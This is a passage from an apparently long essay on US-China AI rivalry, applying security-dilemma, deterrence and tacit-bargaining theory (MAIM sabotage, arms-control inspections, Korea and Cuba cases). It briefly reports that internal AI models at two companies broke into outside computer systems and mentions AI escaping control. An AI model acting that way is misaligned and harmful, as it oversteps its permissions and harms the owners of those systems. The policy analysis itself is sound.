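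Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played for small sums. Each player knew their own type and, unlike a government, the exact payoffs and the chance that their partner was benign. As Kydd predicted, pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate. Benign players made less than 60 per cent of the cooperative gestures when the stakes were lowest and nearly 85 per cent when they were highest. But players were much less trusting than the model predicts. When each had only a one-in-three chance of being benign, 60 to 80 per cent of benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even at intermediate stakes.

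Senders can also overestimate how convincing their signals are. In a 2016 experiment on threats, described in the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members*, Kai Quek found that determined players were more likely to pay for a signal of their resolve, but their opponents did not back down as the senders expected. If reassurance works in the same way, a government that makes a sacrifice to reassure its rival could wrongly assume that the rival has understood, and then take the rival's continued arming as proof of hostility.

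### Seeing through the other side's eyes

Each side could correct Butterfield's mistake by imagining how its own actions look to its rival, but people do not always do this well. Abbe describes an experiment in which students moved objects around a grid on the instructions of a partner who could not see all the objects. The students could work out which objects their partner could see, yet 65 per cent of the Americans at least once moved the wrong object or asked which one their partner meant, compared with only one Chinese student. Another study found similar biases in British and Taiwanese participants, so the difference may depend on the task.

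Taking the rival's perspective may not calm people. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, ran parallel survey experiments with the public in China and the United States. They found thinking consistent with the security dilemma in both countries, and more of it among Chinese respondents. Asking people to take the other country's perspective significantly changed which policies they preferred, often towards escalation. According to the University of Hong Kong's summary, the exercise can backfire when people see a threat to their country's identity and goals.

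When people imagine a rival's point of view, they may rely on what they already believe about the rival. An American who thinks China wants to drive the United States out of Asia will imagine Chinese leaders planning to do so. Even someone who realizes that the rival is afraid has a new reason to expect it to arm.

Perspective-taking may also do very little. The JOP blog's *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes* describes a separate American experiment in which some respondents considered a proposed treaty from the viewpoint of China's or India's leader before giving their own opinion. This had only marginal effects overall.

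All these experiments tested members of the public or students, and officials may react differently. However, Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results and found that political scientists exaggerate how differently elites and the public make decisions. Abbe recommends that officials look for evidence of what the rival thinks and test their assumptions against it, because relying on imagination alone can repeat their existing biases.

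### Can AI development look defensive?

AI may belong in the most dangerous cell of Jervis's table. Rendall and colleagues report that analysts disagree about whether it will favour attackers. Some fear that it could design new biological weapons or find an enemy's missile submarines, while the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could thwart attempts to disarm a nuclear power. It is clearer that offensive and defensive AI are hard to tell apart. A model that finds flaws in software finds the same flaws whether its owner wants to repair or exploit them. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are often inaccurate. A government may therefore not know how capable a rival's AI is, let alone what the rival wants it for.

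*Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Xiao, 2025), published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, applies Herz's idea to the two countries. Washington restricts exports and investment in the name of national security, while Beijing sees these restrictions as an effort to contain China and deny it a legitimate right to technological progress. Xiao also notes that American policymakers grew wary of China's industrial plans and its spending on technology. Xiao proposes, among other remedies, that the two sides agree on "red lines" around the most sensitive areas and not keep expanding them. This could help with the second-order problem, because Beijing could then tell a limited restriction from the first move in a wider campaign.

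Gaining the lead might not make either side feel safer. *The Damocles Delusion* reports an American experiment in which people perceived more threat when their country's power was rising than when it was falling. It also finds that American officials' sense of their country's power helps explain how much threat they saw from the Soviet Union and China during the Cold War.

A government could still reveal something about its intentions by what it does with its models. By Kydd's reasoning, the action would have to hurt an aggressor more than a defender. Publishing research on how to control AI is a weak signal, because an aggressor also wants AI that it can control and may lose little by sharing the method. It is more promising to report newly discovered software flaws so that everyone, including the rival, can repair them, because a defender benefits from the repairs while an aggressor gives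 up a way into the rival's computers. But a hostile government could report minor flaws and keep the valuable ones secret, and its rival would have no easy way to tell.

Letting inspectors confirm that a large data centre is idle would be a stronger signal, because a government seeking dominance would lose time it badly wanted. A peaceful government would lose time too, and might not take the risk if it thought that falling behind would be fatal. It could start by idling one data centre for a few weeks, but an aggressor might be willing to make the same small concession. Kydd's model predicts this difficulty when trust is low.

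### Intentions can change

Realists, who explain world politics mainly by power and the absence of any authority above states, doubt that reassurance can achieve much. In *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, Rosato (2026) argues that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. He rejects the theory that this depends on the balance between offence and defence. Other realists hold that a state can almost never be confident about another's intentions and must prepare for the worst.

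Future intentions are the hardest to be sure of. Current Affairs' *What Everyone Should Know About the ‘Security Dilemma’* (2024) cites the Chinese political scientist Shiping Tang, who says that states cannot be sure of each other's present or future intentions. Suppose it were common knowledge today that Beijing was benign, but there was a 5 per cent chance each year that it would turn hostile for good. Without new reassurance, Washington's confidence that Beijing was still benign would fall below 50 per cent after 14 years. With the payoffs in Kydd's model, a benign state playing a single round cooperates only if it is at least 50 per cent sure that its rival is benign, so Washington would then stop cooperating.

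APLN's *Security Dilemma Sensibility And China*, an essay about recognising the fear that one's own actions cause, questions whether China and the United States really have defensive intentions now. The answer matters because the remedies for greed and insecurity conflict. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, notes that the usual advice for dealing with a greedy state is to deter it with military strength and firm resolve. If the state is merely insecure, the same policy can frighten it into arming further.

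Preparing for the worst is also risky when it provokes the rival, especially if the resulting race could end in a loss of control. A rival's changing intentions matter less when a state can respond in time. Washington could accept a pause with regular inspections without knowing who will govern China in 14 years, because it could resume work if Beijing did. It would need far more confidence to let Beijing build the first superintelligence, since a later, more hostile Chinese government would inherit it and Washington might have no chance to catch up.

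## When does revealing a capability or a danger help deterrence?

A government that wants to deter a rival has to show that it could do harm, because a threat works only if the rival knows about it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) illustrates this with Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*. In the film, the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life on earth if the United States launches a nuclear attack, but a rogue American general orders an attack before Moscow has told anyone about the machine. When the Soviet ambassador reveals that it exists, another American general calls the claim a trick.

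Moscow could have revealed the machine without making it any less effective. Many real weapons, however, are less useful once the enemy knows about them.

### Why strong states hide their strength

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asks why two states that would both lose by fighting don't simply tell each other how strong they are. One obstacle is that states are tempted to bluff, which makes any claim of strength hard to believe. The other is that a strong state may reduce its chances of winning a war by revealing how it would fight.

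Japan faced both obstacles in 1904. Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had far better intelligence about the forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. Russian leaders might have given way over Korea and Manchuria if they had known what Japan knew. But they had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the army, and revealing Japan's plan of attack would have helped them defend themselves.

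Fearon left the theory of the second obstacle to others. Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, develops it using a puzzle from the Korean War. In the autumn of 1950, American-led United Nations forces were advancing through North Korea towards China. China wanted to stop them, and it secretly moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea. Soldiers marching by day had orders to stand still when aircraft appeared. American commanders thought they faced no more than about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" and launched an offensive on 24 November, but a Chinese counter-attack defeated it. Schelling found the secrecy hard to explain, because an early and conspicuous entry might have persuaded the UN forces to stop.

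Slantchev argues that showing strength leaves a state worse off if the enemy fights anyway, because the enemy will be prepared. Suppose a strong state has an 80 per cent chance of winning against an unprepared enemy but only 50 per cent against a prepared one. The prize is worth 1, and fighting reduces the state's payoff by 0.1. If the state hides its strength, the enemy attacks, and the war is worth 0.7 to the state. If it shows its strength, it keeps the whole prize when the enemy backs down, but the war is worth only 0.4 when the enemy fights. The state should therefore show its strength only if it thinks the enemy is more than 50 per cent likely to back down.

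In Slantchev's fuller model, the states also bargain before they fight. A strong state sometimes demands only as much as a weak one would, accepting a worse peace deal so that it can surprise its opponent if war comes. The lack of a threatening display is therefore poor evidence of weakness, though Washington took it as a sign of Chinese weakness in 1950. Scholars disagree about the 1950 case. Some think that China's warnings were credible and Washington wrongly dismissed them, while others think that Beijing wanted to fight all along.

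### Which secrets are worth revealing?

In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) study "clandestine capabilities", which may stop working once the enemy learns of them. For example, an enemy that learns of a method of breaking into its computer network can repair the flaw the method depends on. Green and Long argue that the decision to reveal or conceal such a capability depends mainly on whether the owner has other ways to do the same job and on how easily the enemy could respond.

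| | The rival could counter it easily | The rival would struggle to counter it |
|---|---|---|
| **The owner has no substitute** | Conceal | Depends on the case |
| **The owner has substitutes** | Depends on the case | Reveal |

In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed CANOPY WING, a way to disrupt Soviet military command systems. It offered a large advantage in a war, but Moscow could have fixed the weakness fairly easily if it had known about it, so Washington kept it secret. After Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, however, Washington released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow's account was false. Washington had other ways to listen, and changing procedures would have been slow and expensive for the Soviet air defence forces.

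The value of disclosure also depends on timing. In *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*, a 2021 podcast episode from International Security, Long says that a state fighting for survival will simply use what it has. In a crisis, disclosure may delay the rival only briefly, because the rival can back down, repair its weaknesses and return in two years. Long sees more value in disclosure during a long peacetime competition, when it can influence what the rival decides to build.

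Green and Long's main case is the American tracking of Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. In the 1960s the United States could track these submarines well, and it had no other source of warning of a major war that was as good. It also expected the Soviet Union to find a countermeasure quickly if it learned of the tracking, so it guarded the secret closely. John Walker, a spy in the US Navy, revealed the secret to the Soviet Union, which then built longer-range missiles and kept the submarines nearer home, where it could protect them.

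By the 1980s the United States had recovered some of its ability to find Soviet submarines, and this time its admirals discussed it openly in Congress. They believed that Soviet shipyards would have great trouble building quieter submarines. A former official told Green and Long that the aim was to show Moscow a mountain too high to climb. Long considers the disclosures fairly effective. But the foreword to Cote's history of the contest dates the first truly quiet Soviet nuclear submarines to the mid-1980s, so building them may have been easier than Washington thought.

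A state can sometimes show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. Holmes (2020) recommends this in *Article Review 145*, his review of Green and Long. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting Moscow learn that they were effective while feeding it false technical details. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft.

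A rival may not believe a partial disclosure. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, points out that states also reveal things to make competitors waste money on defences against a capability they only partly understand. A government that knows this has good reason to doubt a half-explained secret. It can also be misled by appearances. Holmes notes that Soviet warships, with their missiles and guns crowded on deck, looked more formidable than American ships with better missiles hidden in their hulls.

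For AI, these conditions suggest that a general ability is safer to reveal than a particular secret. If the United States showed China one flaw in Chinese military software, China could fix it. But if the United States showed that an AI model could find hundreds of such flaws, China could fix only the ones it had seen and would still have to worry about the rest.

### When inspectors can see too much

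Openness can endanger a state even when both sides want an agreement. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is the monitoring it requires. Each side must see enough to be sure that the other is complying, but not so much that it gains a military advantage. The Belfer Center's notice of a seminar by Vaynman, *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, explains that information used to check compliance can also reveal a state's other capabilities or its targets.

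Suppose Washington would trust a pause in AI development only if inspectors could visit at least 80 per cent of China's large data centres. Beijing might fear that anyone who had seen more than half of them could cripple the rest of its computing in a war. No number of visits would then satisfy both governments, even if both wanted the pause and intended to keep it. Common knowledge of their good intentions today would not help much, because a hostile government could still use the inspectors' notes later.

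AI hardware serves both civilian and military purposes, so inspectors looking for a dangerous training run could also learn about commercial secrets and weapons research. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that an AI system could inspect the site and report only whether the facility was complying. They call the idea speculative. Both governments would also have to trust that the inspecting system had no hidden loyalty to the other side.

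### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also propose a form of deterrence for AI, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state tried to build superintelligence alone, its rivals would be in danger whether that state kept control of the AI or lost it, so they would sabotage the project before it could succeed. A state that expected this would not make the attempt.

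The sabotage could begin with spying and covert interference, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI powers are already in this situation, because large projects are hard to protect. A data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and a rival could strike during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues write that "each side's readiness to maim must be common knowledge", so that neither side misreads an act of sabotage and escalates needlessly.

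Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that nobody could miss. In MAIM, the saboteur has to act before the superintelligence exists, so it must notice the project in time. For the threat to restrain Washington, Washington must believe that:

- Beijing would see an American monopoly on superintelligence as a threat to its survival.
- Beijing would recognise an attempt early enough to stop it.
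- Beijing could disable the project for long enough to matter.
- Beijing would attack despite the risk of American retaliation.
- Beijing would leave American AI alone if Washington held back, and would not make its own attempt.

Beijing must believe the same things about Washington. Each government also needs to know that the other has understood its threat. If Beijing thought Washington had dismissed its warnings, it would expect an American attempt and might attack at the first ambiguous sign.

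Suppose a successful attempt would be worth 1 to Washington and a sabotaged one would be worth −0.5. Washington would hold back only if it thought the chance of successful sabotage was above two-thirds. If it thought Beijing was 80 per cent likely to notice in time, 80 per cent likely to attack if it noticed, and 80 per cent likely to succeed if it attacked, the overall chance would be about 51 per cent, so Washington would go ahead. If the sabotage would also start a war that made the outcome worse for Washington by a further 4, a 20 per cent chance of successful sabotage would be enough to deter it. But Beijing would suffer in the war too, which would make its threat to attack less believable.

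Delaney makes a similar calculation in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power. If so, he thinks China is 60 per cent likely to delay the American project by at least six months through sabotage, and the United States is then 60 per cent likely to back down. Together these give about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM works. One reason to doubt the first step is that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models can lead to superintelligence, and a government that does not see the danger cannot make a believable threat to prevent it.

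The threat also relies on a capability that Green and Long would expect a state to hide. If Beijing proved that it had secret access to an American laboratory's network, the laboratory would shut it out. Beijing could more safely point to weaknesses that take years to remove, such as a data centre's exposure to missiles, but exploiting them would be much more likely to start a war.

### Can rivals see an attempt coming?

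AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that intelligence services may be unable to do the monitoring that MAIM requires. They can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm, which could matter just as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that cost considerably less than leading American ones. Spies could also miss a breakthrough because it happens too quickly or because there are too many laboratories to watch. Spying could itself cause a crisis, because someone who can measure a rival's progress may also be able to steal it.

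Even fairly accurate monitoring could produce many false alarms. Suppose that one large AI project in twenty is an attempt at dominance, and that analysts identify 90 per cent of these attempts but also raise the alarm over 10 per cent of ordinary projects. Only about 32 per cent of their alarms would be genuine. A government that attacked after every alarm would hit an ordinary project about two times out of three, while one that waited for better evidence might miss a real attempt.

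A state making an attempt would try to look harmless, as the Chinese army did in 1950. AI Frontiers expects such states to spread false information that understates their progress. If rivals know this, reassuring evidence loses some of its value. AI Frontiers also describes a spiral in which each side thinks the other will attack on suspicion, and so considers attacking first.

Delaney gives several replies. China is good at espionage, and American companies probably cannot keep their technical progress secret from it. The computing needed for advanced AI is concentrated in a few places. He expects the move to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave time to react. A threat can also deter without a precise trigger. Russia does not know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it is more careful than it would be if it knew nobody would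 fire. If China began with small acts of sabotage, Washington would learn what China objected to and have time to negotiate.

These replies address missed attempts better than false alarms. A vague threat may make Washington cautious, but it doesn't help Beijing tell a cloud-computing centre from an attempt at dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that the threat of sabotage gives each side a reason to accept inspections, which would protect its ordinary data centres. But this brings back Coe and Vaynman's problem in an unusually severe form, because the rival inspecting the site has openly said it might destroy the site.

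Delaney notes that people who favour MAIM might want American laboratories to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that China could see what they were doing. This would make secret attempts harder, but it would also help China steal the models and make an attempt itself.

Full transparency would not remove every reason to fight. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and puts more weight on another of his causes of war, which is that states cannot always commit to keeping a bargain. The United States could open its laboratories to China and still be unable to prove that it would not use a superintelligence against China once it had one.

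### Showing a rival the danger

A government reveals a capability so that its rival will fear it. It can also reveal a danger to both of them, hoping the rival will become more careful. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their internal models had broken into outside computer systems. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at CSET and former OpenAI board member, has argued for showing China what the companies observed.

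A break-in is evidence of both a danger and a capability, so revealing it may not persuade a rival to pause. In the earlier worked example, a government prefers a joint pause once it puts the danger above 10 per cent. If American evidence raised Beijing's estimate from 5 to 15 per cent, Beijing would want a joint pause, provided it valued winning no more than before. But a model that can break into other people's computers may also look like a useful weapon. If the same evidence tripled the value Beijing placed on winning, the threshold would rise to 25 per cent, and Beijing would still want to race.

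AI companies profit from a reputation for powerful models, and announcing that a model has done something alarming also advertises what it can do. Chinese officials might therefore take the disclosure as a boast and conclude that they were further behind than they had thought.

They might equally suspect a trick to slow China down. Even an accurate warning can fail if the listener suspects a bluff. Fearon recounts that in July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told Germany's ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. Germany's leaders had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" and gave the warning little weight.

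Two things could make Beijing more likely to accept the disclosure as a warning. The companies admitted that their own models had done something they should not have, which could lose them customers and bring stricter regulation. They also admitted this in public, where American officials, customers and competitors could challenge a false account. Neither point is conclusive, since a company might think looking powerful was worth some embarrassment.

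Better still, Chinese researchers could test whether their own models behaved similarly under similar conditions. If they did, Beijing would not have to trust the American account. Revealing a danger has this advantage over revealing a secret weapon because Washington wants Beijing to respond to a warning, whereas a weapon loses its usefulness if Beijing learns how to counter it.

Deciding what to show would still be difficult, because complete records of a break-in could teach Chinese intelligence new methods of attack or expose unrepaired flaws. A summary would be safer to share but easier to dismiss. The companies could describe the task, the safeguards and the model's behaviour while leaving out the technical methods. The United States did this with stealth aircraft, but it also released false details. The companies should avoid that, because if Beijing later caught them in one fabrication,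 it would have reason to doubt every other warning.

If Washington shared a remedy along with the warning, and this helped Beijing reduce the danger from 15 per cent to 5, a race would be safer. But in the worked example, Beijing would again prefer racing alone to a joint pause. Washington might still think sharing the remedy worthwhile, because a Chinese AI that escaped control would harm Americans too.

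The disclosures came from companies, so Beijing could learn little from them about how worried the American government was. A briefing by American officials would be better evidence, especially if Washington had also slowed its own most dangerous projects. It would be reluctant to do that if it were only trying to make China fall behind.

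## Can restraint rest on things both sides know but neither says?

A public revelation can make restraint harder because a leader may have to respond to it. The political scientist Austin Carson argues in *Secret Wars* (2018) that governments often understand this. When a great power secretly joins a war, its rivals usually find out, and they sometimes help hide it. Carson calls this collusion, although the rivals seldom discuss it.

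*Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy 2019) explains Carson's view that secrecy guards against two dangers. Hawks at home may push a leader into retaliating, and rivals may misjudge each other's willingness to keep the war small. Carson borrows the sociologist Erving Goffman's comparison of social life to a theatre. The rivals are like actors who see each other backstage, while the public sees only the performance of a limited war.

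Suppose a president learns that a rival's pilots are secretly shooting down his aircraft. Tolerating this does him 2 units of harm, while retaliating could start a wider war and would do him 10 on average, so he tolerates it. If he had to admit what he knew, and voters would then punish inaction by a further 9 units, tolerating it would do him 11 units of harm and he would retaliate. The two governments would know no more about each other than before. Rumours alone might not have this effect, because a voter who hears one can't be sure that it is true, that other voters believe it or that the president knows.

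Carson examined foreign interventions in the Spanish Civil War, Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan. In *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (Goddard 2020), a set of reviews of Carson's book, the political scientist John Schuessler reports that the theory gets both the outcome and the process right in 12 of 16 interventions. But Carson limited the theory to local wars that had not yet escalated to a large scale, so this score does not show how often silence fails to contain a war.

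### Soviet pilots over Korea

Carson's most striking case, which he also analysed in *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), is the air war over Korea. In November 1950, American airmen began to meet the MiG-15, a new Soviet-built jet fighter, often with a Soviet pilot. By the estimate in Goddard's roundtable, the Soviet Union sent between 40,000 and 70,000 people to fight in the air or operate anti-aircraft defences, and they took part in every major air battle until the spring of 1953.

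Stalin did not want to give the United States a pretext for a nuclear attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Russians in MiG Alley* (1991) describes how his pilots wore North Korean uniforms and flew aircraft with North Korean markings. They were supposed to speak Korean over the radio, reading from lists of phrases spelled out in Russian letters. This was impractical in a dogfight, and the rules gradually relaxed. But the pilots still had to stay over communist-held territory and away from the Yellow Sea, where UN forces might capture them. One pilot who came down behind UN lines in May 1951 shot himself.

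The disguise did not fool American intelligence for long. At the end of March 1951, the CIA (1951) reported that the Air Force had overheard pilots and ground controllers speaking "excellent Russian", and called this the first acceptable evidence that Soviet airmen were fighting. An American who monitored these conversations recalled in American Heritage that the Soviet controllers changed their call signs to confuse eavesdroppers, but that the Americans still recognised them because they knew their voices as well as those of radio comedians. Air Force analysts concluded in July 1952 that Soviet pilots had flown at least 75 per cent of the MiG-15s in combat from March to May, according to a CIA bulletin in the online archive ibiblio (1952). Chinese pilots had flown 10 per cent, and the analysts could not identify the rest.

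That month, American intelligence agencies wrote in an estimate, the State Department's *Communist Capabilities and Probable Courses of Action in Korea*, that "a de facto air war exists" between the UN and the Soviet Union. They also considered what Moscow thought Washington would tolerate. They judged that Moscow almost certainly believed it could send more airmen over North Korea and Manchuria, by its existing methods, without serious risk of a wider war, but they doubted that Moscow believed the same about UN-held territory.

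It is harder to tell how much Moscow knew about what Washington knew. The changing call signs suggest that Soviet commanders expected eavesdroppers. In April 1953 the UN Command offered cash to any MiG pilot who defected, and it broadcast the offer in Russian. Moscow jammed the broadcasts. By then, each government had strong evidence that the other knew who was flying the MiGs.

The two publics knew much less. An American reporter wrote about the Soviet pilots in 1951, but both governments denied they were there. Soviet citizens heard only that the dead had been on a "special mission". Paul Nitze, then head of policy planning at the State Department, later explained that the American public would have demanded retaliation if it had known, "and we did not want war with the Soviets". Soviet veterans began to speak openly in 1989.

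Nitze's explanation fits Carson's theory, but Washington had another reason to keep quiet. Its best evidence came from intercepted radio traffic, and publishing that evidence could have led Soviet commanders to protect their communications better. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Washington could have accused Moscow without mentioning the intercepts, by citing American pilots' reports of fair-haired men ejecting from damaged MiGs.

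### Limits that nobody negotiated

Rivals can settle on limits by watching what each other does, which Schelling called tacit bargaining. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he compared this to the problem facing a couple separated in a department store. The couple need a meeting place that both will think of, and rivals need a limit that both will recognise, such as a river or a complete ban on one kind of weapon. "No poison gas" is easy to recognise, but if each side may use a little gas, they have to guess how much, where and against whom.

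The Korean War had conspicuous limits of this kind. American rules generally kept pilots from following MiGs across the Yalu River, the Chinese border, though some did. Soviet pilots stayed on their own side of the front line. Each government could see where the other's aircraft went and adjust its own behaviour without having to admit that they were fighting each other.

Two governments can therefore have common knowledge of a fact while saying nothing about it to the public, because common knowledge belongs to a particular group. It is doubtful that Washington and Moscow had common knowledge in the strict sense. The American records show a few levels of belief about Soviet beliefs, which may have been enough for restraint. Washington could also have misread the Soviet limits. Moscow kept its pilots away from UN-held territory to avoid their capture, and Washington could have mistaken that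 precaution for a wish to keep the war small.

### The missiles in Turkey

The secret trade that helped end the Cuban missile crisis supports the theory of common knowledge more clearly, because the two sides discussed it face to face. On the night of 27 October 1962, the president's brother Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, alone. He proposed that the Soviet Union withdraw its missiles from Cuba in return for an American promise not to invade. Dobrynin (1962) reported in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* that he then asked about the American missiles in Turkey. Kennedy replied that the president was willing to remove those too, within four or five months, but could not say so publicly. He explained that NATO had formally approved the missiles, and that announcing their withdrawal without consulting the allies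 would tear the alliance apart. He added that only two or three other people in Washington knew of the offer.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, tried to record the bargain in a letter. Robert Kennedy handed the letter back on 30 October, as Dobrynin (1962) reported in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin*. He said that such a letter might surface one day and ruin his political career. But he confirmed the agreement aloud, and did so again when Dobrynin asked whether the president really stood by it. Dobrynin told him that Moscow would keep it strictly secret.

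The two men could hear each other accept both the bargain and the need for silence, so they didn't have to keep exchanging confirmations. Their governments still had to trust their reports, but Moscow had an explicit promise and knew why it could not be public.

Americans heard about the promise not to invade Cuba but not about the trade. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) describes how President Kennedy misled even three former presidents by telephone. Letters between a journalist and his editor indicate that Kennedy secretly supplied a quotation for a magazine article accusing Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the UN, of appeasement for wanting to trade bases. Stevenson had privately advised the trade that Kennedy then made. According to the National Security Archive, former officials such as McGeorge Bundy and Dean Rusk insisted for years that Robert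 Kennedy had given only an informal assurance, and they did not fully acknowledge the agreement until Dobrynin disclosed the details in 1989.

Robert Kennedy said he feared that publicity would damage the alliance and his own career, not that the public would demand war. The case therefore shows that secrecy can make a concession possible. This differs slightly from Carson's claim that secrecy prevents escalation.

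### Israel's undeclared arsenal

Israel has long refused to confirm or deny that it has nuclear weapons, a policy known as nuclear opacity. Historians generally trace American acceptance of this policy to a private meeting between Richard Nixon and Golda Meir in 1969. In a 2019 interview with E-International Relations, Austin Carson says American leaders have long feared that if the programme were exposed, other states might take it as a sign that more countries would break the rules against spreading nuclear weapons, and might start programmes of their own.

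The two governments thus had an understanding about the weapons that neither explained to its public. But people around the world now assume that Israel has the bomb, and its enemies need only believe this for the weapons to deter them.

An announcement could still make a difference. Neighbouring leaders can more easily avoid responding to a weapon its owner has never declared. If Israel declared its weapon, citizens of neighbouring countries would know that the whole region had heard, and might ask what their governments intended to do. Winter-Levy stresses this distinction between knowing something and acknowledging it. He cites the legal scholar Alexandra Perina, who argues that acts a state refuses to acknowledge cannot count as evidence of the state practice that forms customary international law.

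But Israel and the United States are friends, so their arrangement is weak evidence that enemies could do the same. It also concerns a weapon that already exists, whereas an AI pause would have to stop one from being built.

### How silence fails

A rival can easily misread silence. It may think that the other government accepts its actions, has not noticed them or is afraid to object, and only the first is an understanding between them. In 1950, Washington took China's quiet entry into Korea as a sign of weakness.

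Secrecy can also mean that officials in the same government know different things. In December 1951, just over eight months after the CIA reported the Russian voices, the agency's *Communist Capabilities and Probable Courses of Action in Korea Through Mid-1952* (1951) called it only "probable" that Soviet airmen were flying. An official who relied on it would have been less sure of their involvement than the people intercepting the radio traffic. The intercepts may have been too sensitive for a document with a wider readership.

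In his E-International Relations interview, Carson accepts that collusion can encourage secret interventions, because a state may be more willing to intervene if it is confident that its rival will not expose the intervention. Silence could therefore keep each war smaller but make secret interventions more common.

Unwritten understandings also depend on the people who made them. By the end of 1964, President Kennedy was dead and Khrushchev had lost power. The missile trade survived because the United States had already removed the missiles from Turkey in April 1963, so nobody had to remember the promise. A promise to refrain from something indefinitely would have needed successors who knew about it and felt bound by it. The cover-up also meant that a later president who believed the official story would have concluded that firmness alone had made Khrushchev retreat.

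Leaks are particularly dangerous for democratic leaders. In Goddard's roundtable, Jessica Weeks argues that voters may think a president weak if he seems to be doing nothing, and may feel deceived if they later learn he was acting in secret. Winter-Levy adds that commercial satellites, smartphones and private investigators have made covert action much easier to expose. But a government can keep up the pretence after exposure. American aid to Afghan rebels in the 1980s remained officially covert despite wide press coverage, and Carson thinks refusing to acknowledge such an operation can still signal a wish to keep a war limited.

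Schuessler's objection is harder to answer. He suspects that great powers kept these wars quiet because they could tolerate losing them. He doubts that the theory would apply to a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, where far more would be at stake.

### Quiet restraint on AI

Applying Carson's theory about wars to an AI race is an inference that the historical cases only partly support. The closest parallel is the kind of unacknowledged sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose as a deterrent. Carson suggests that cyber technology, like aircraft and submarines before it, may give states new ways to use force covertly. If Chinese hackers damaged an American training run and neither government acknowledged it, Washington could repair the damage and improve its security without having to answer public demands for revenge.

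But training runs also fail for ordinary reasons. Washington might mistake sabotage for an ordinary failure and miss the warning, or blame Beijing for an accident. In Korea, by contrast, the Americans listening in knew whom they were fighting because they heard Russian voices.

The two governments might also slow their most dangerous projects while telling voters that they intended to win the race. Each would then have to know that the other's speeches were meant for voters at home. A private conversation could establish this, as Robert Kennedy's did about Turkey, if each side had a way to check that the other had slowed down.

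Purely tacit restraint would be much harder, because AI training has no obvious boundary like the Yalu River in the Korean War. Even if both governments were willing to stop at some amount of computing power, neither could work out the other's limit by watching its data centres, because a training run just under the limit could look the same from outside as one well over it. A complete halt would be a more natural limit, like a ban on poison gas, but a government could hide a violation by using computers that still served ordinary customers.

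The governments would therefore probably have to state the limit to each other, and then to the companies that had to obey it. A handful of American officials could keep the secret about Turkey, but a secret limit on AI would have to be kept by engineers at several competing companies for as long as the danger lasted. If either government thought that losing the race would threaten its survival, the stakes would look more like those over Taiwan than those in Korea.

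Carson's theory also assumes that voters are more eager to escalate than their leaders. But Schuessler points out that leaders have also used secrecy to get around voters who were more reluctant to fight than they were. If people fear AI more than their governments do, publicity could strengthen restraint, and the secrecy that protected a quiet pause could also hide a decision to race.

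## What do joint declarations by leaders achieve?

Rival leaders can announce an understanding together instead of keeping it quiet. In November 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Five nuclear powers repeated the sentence in January 2022, weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

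A joint declaration could create common knowledge that both leaders accept some fact. It could also give officials a phrase to quote when they argue for restraint, and it could make a leader lose support at home if he broke his word.

### Geneva, 1985

According to the National Security Archive (2005), neither side had drafted a final statement before Reagan and Gorbachev met, partly because the two wanted such different things. Gorbachev wanted Reagan to reaffirm SALT II, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that the United States had never ratified. He also wanted a stricter reading of the treaty limiting missile defences, which would effectively have ended Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles. He got neither, but he did get the sentence about nuclear war and a pledge by both sides not to seek military superiority.

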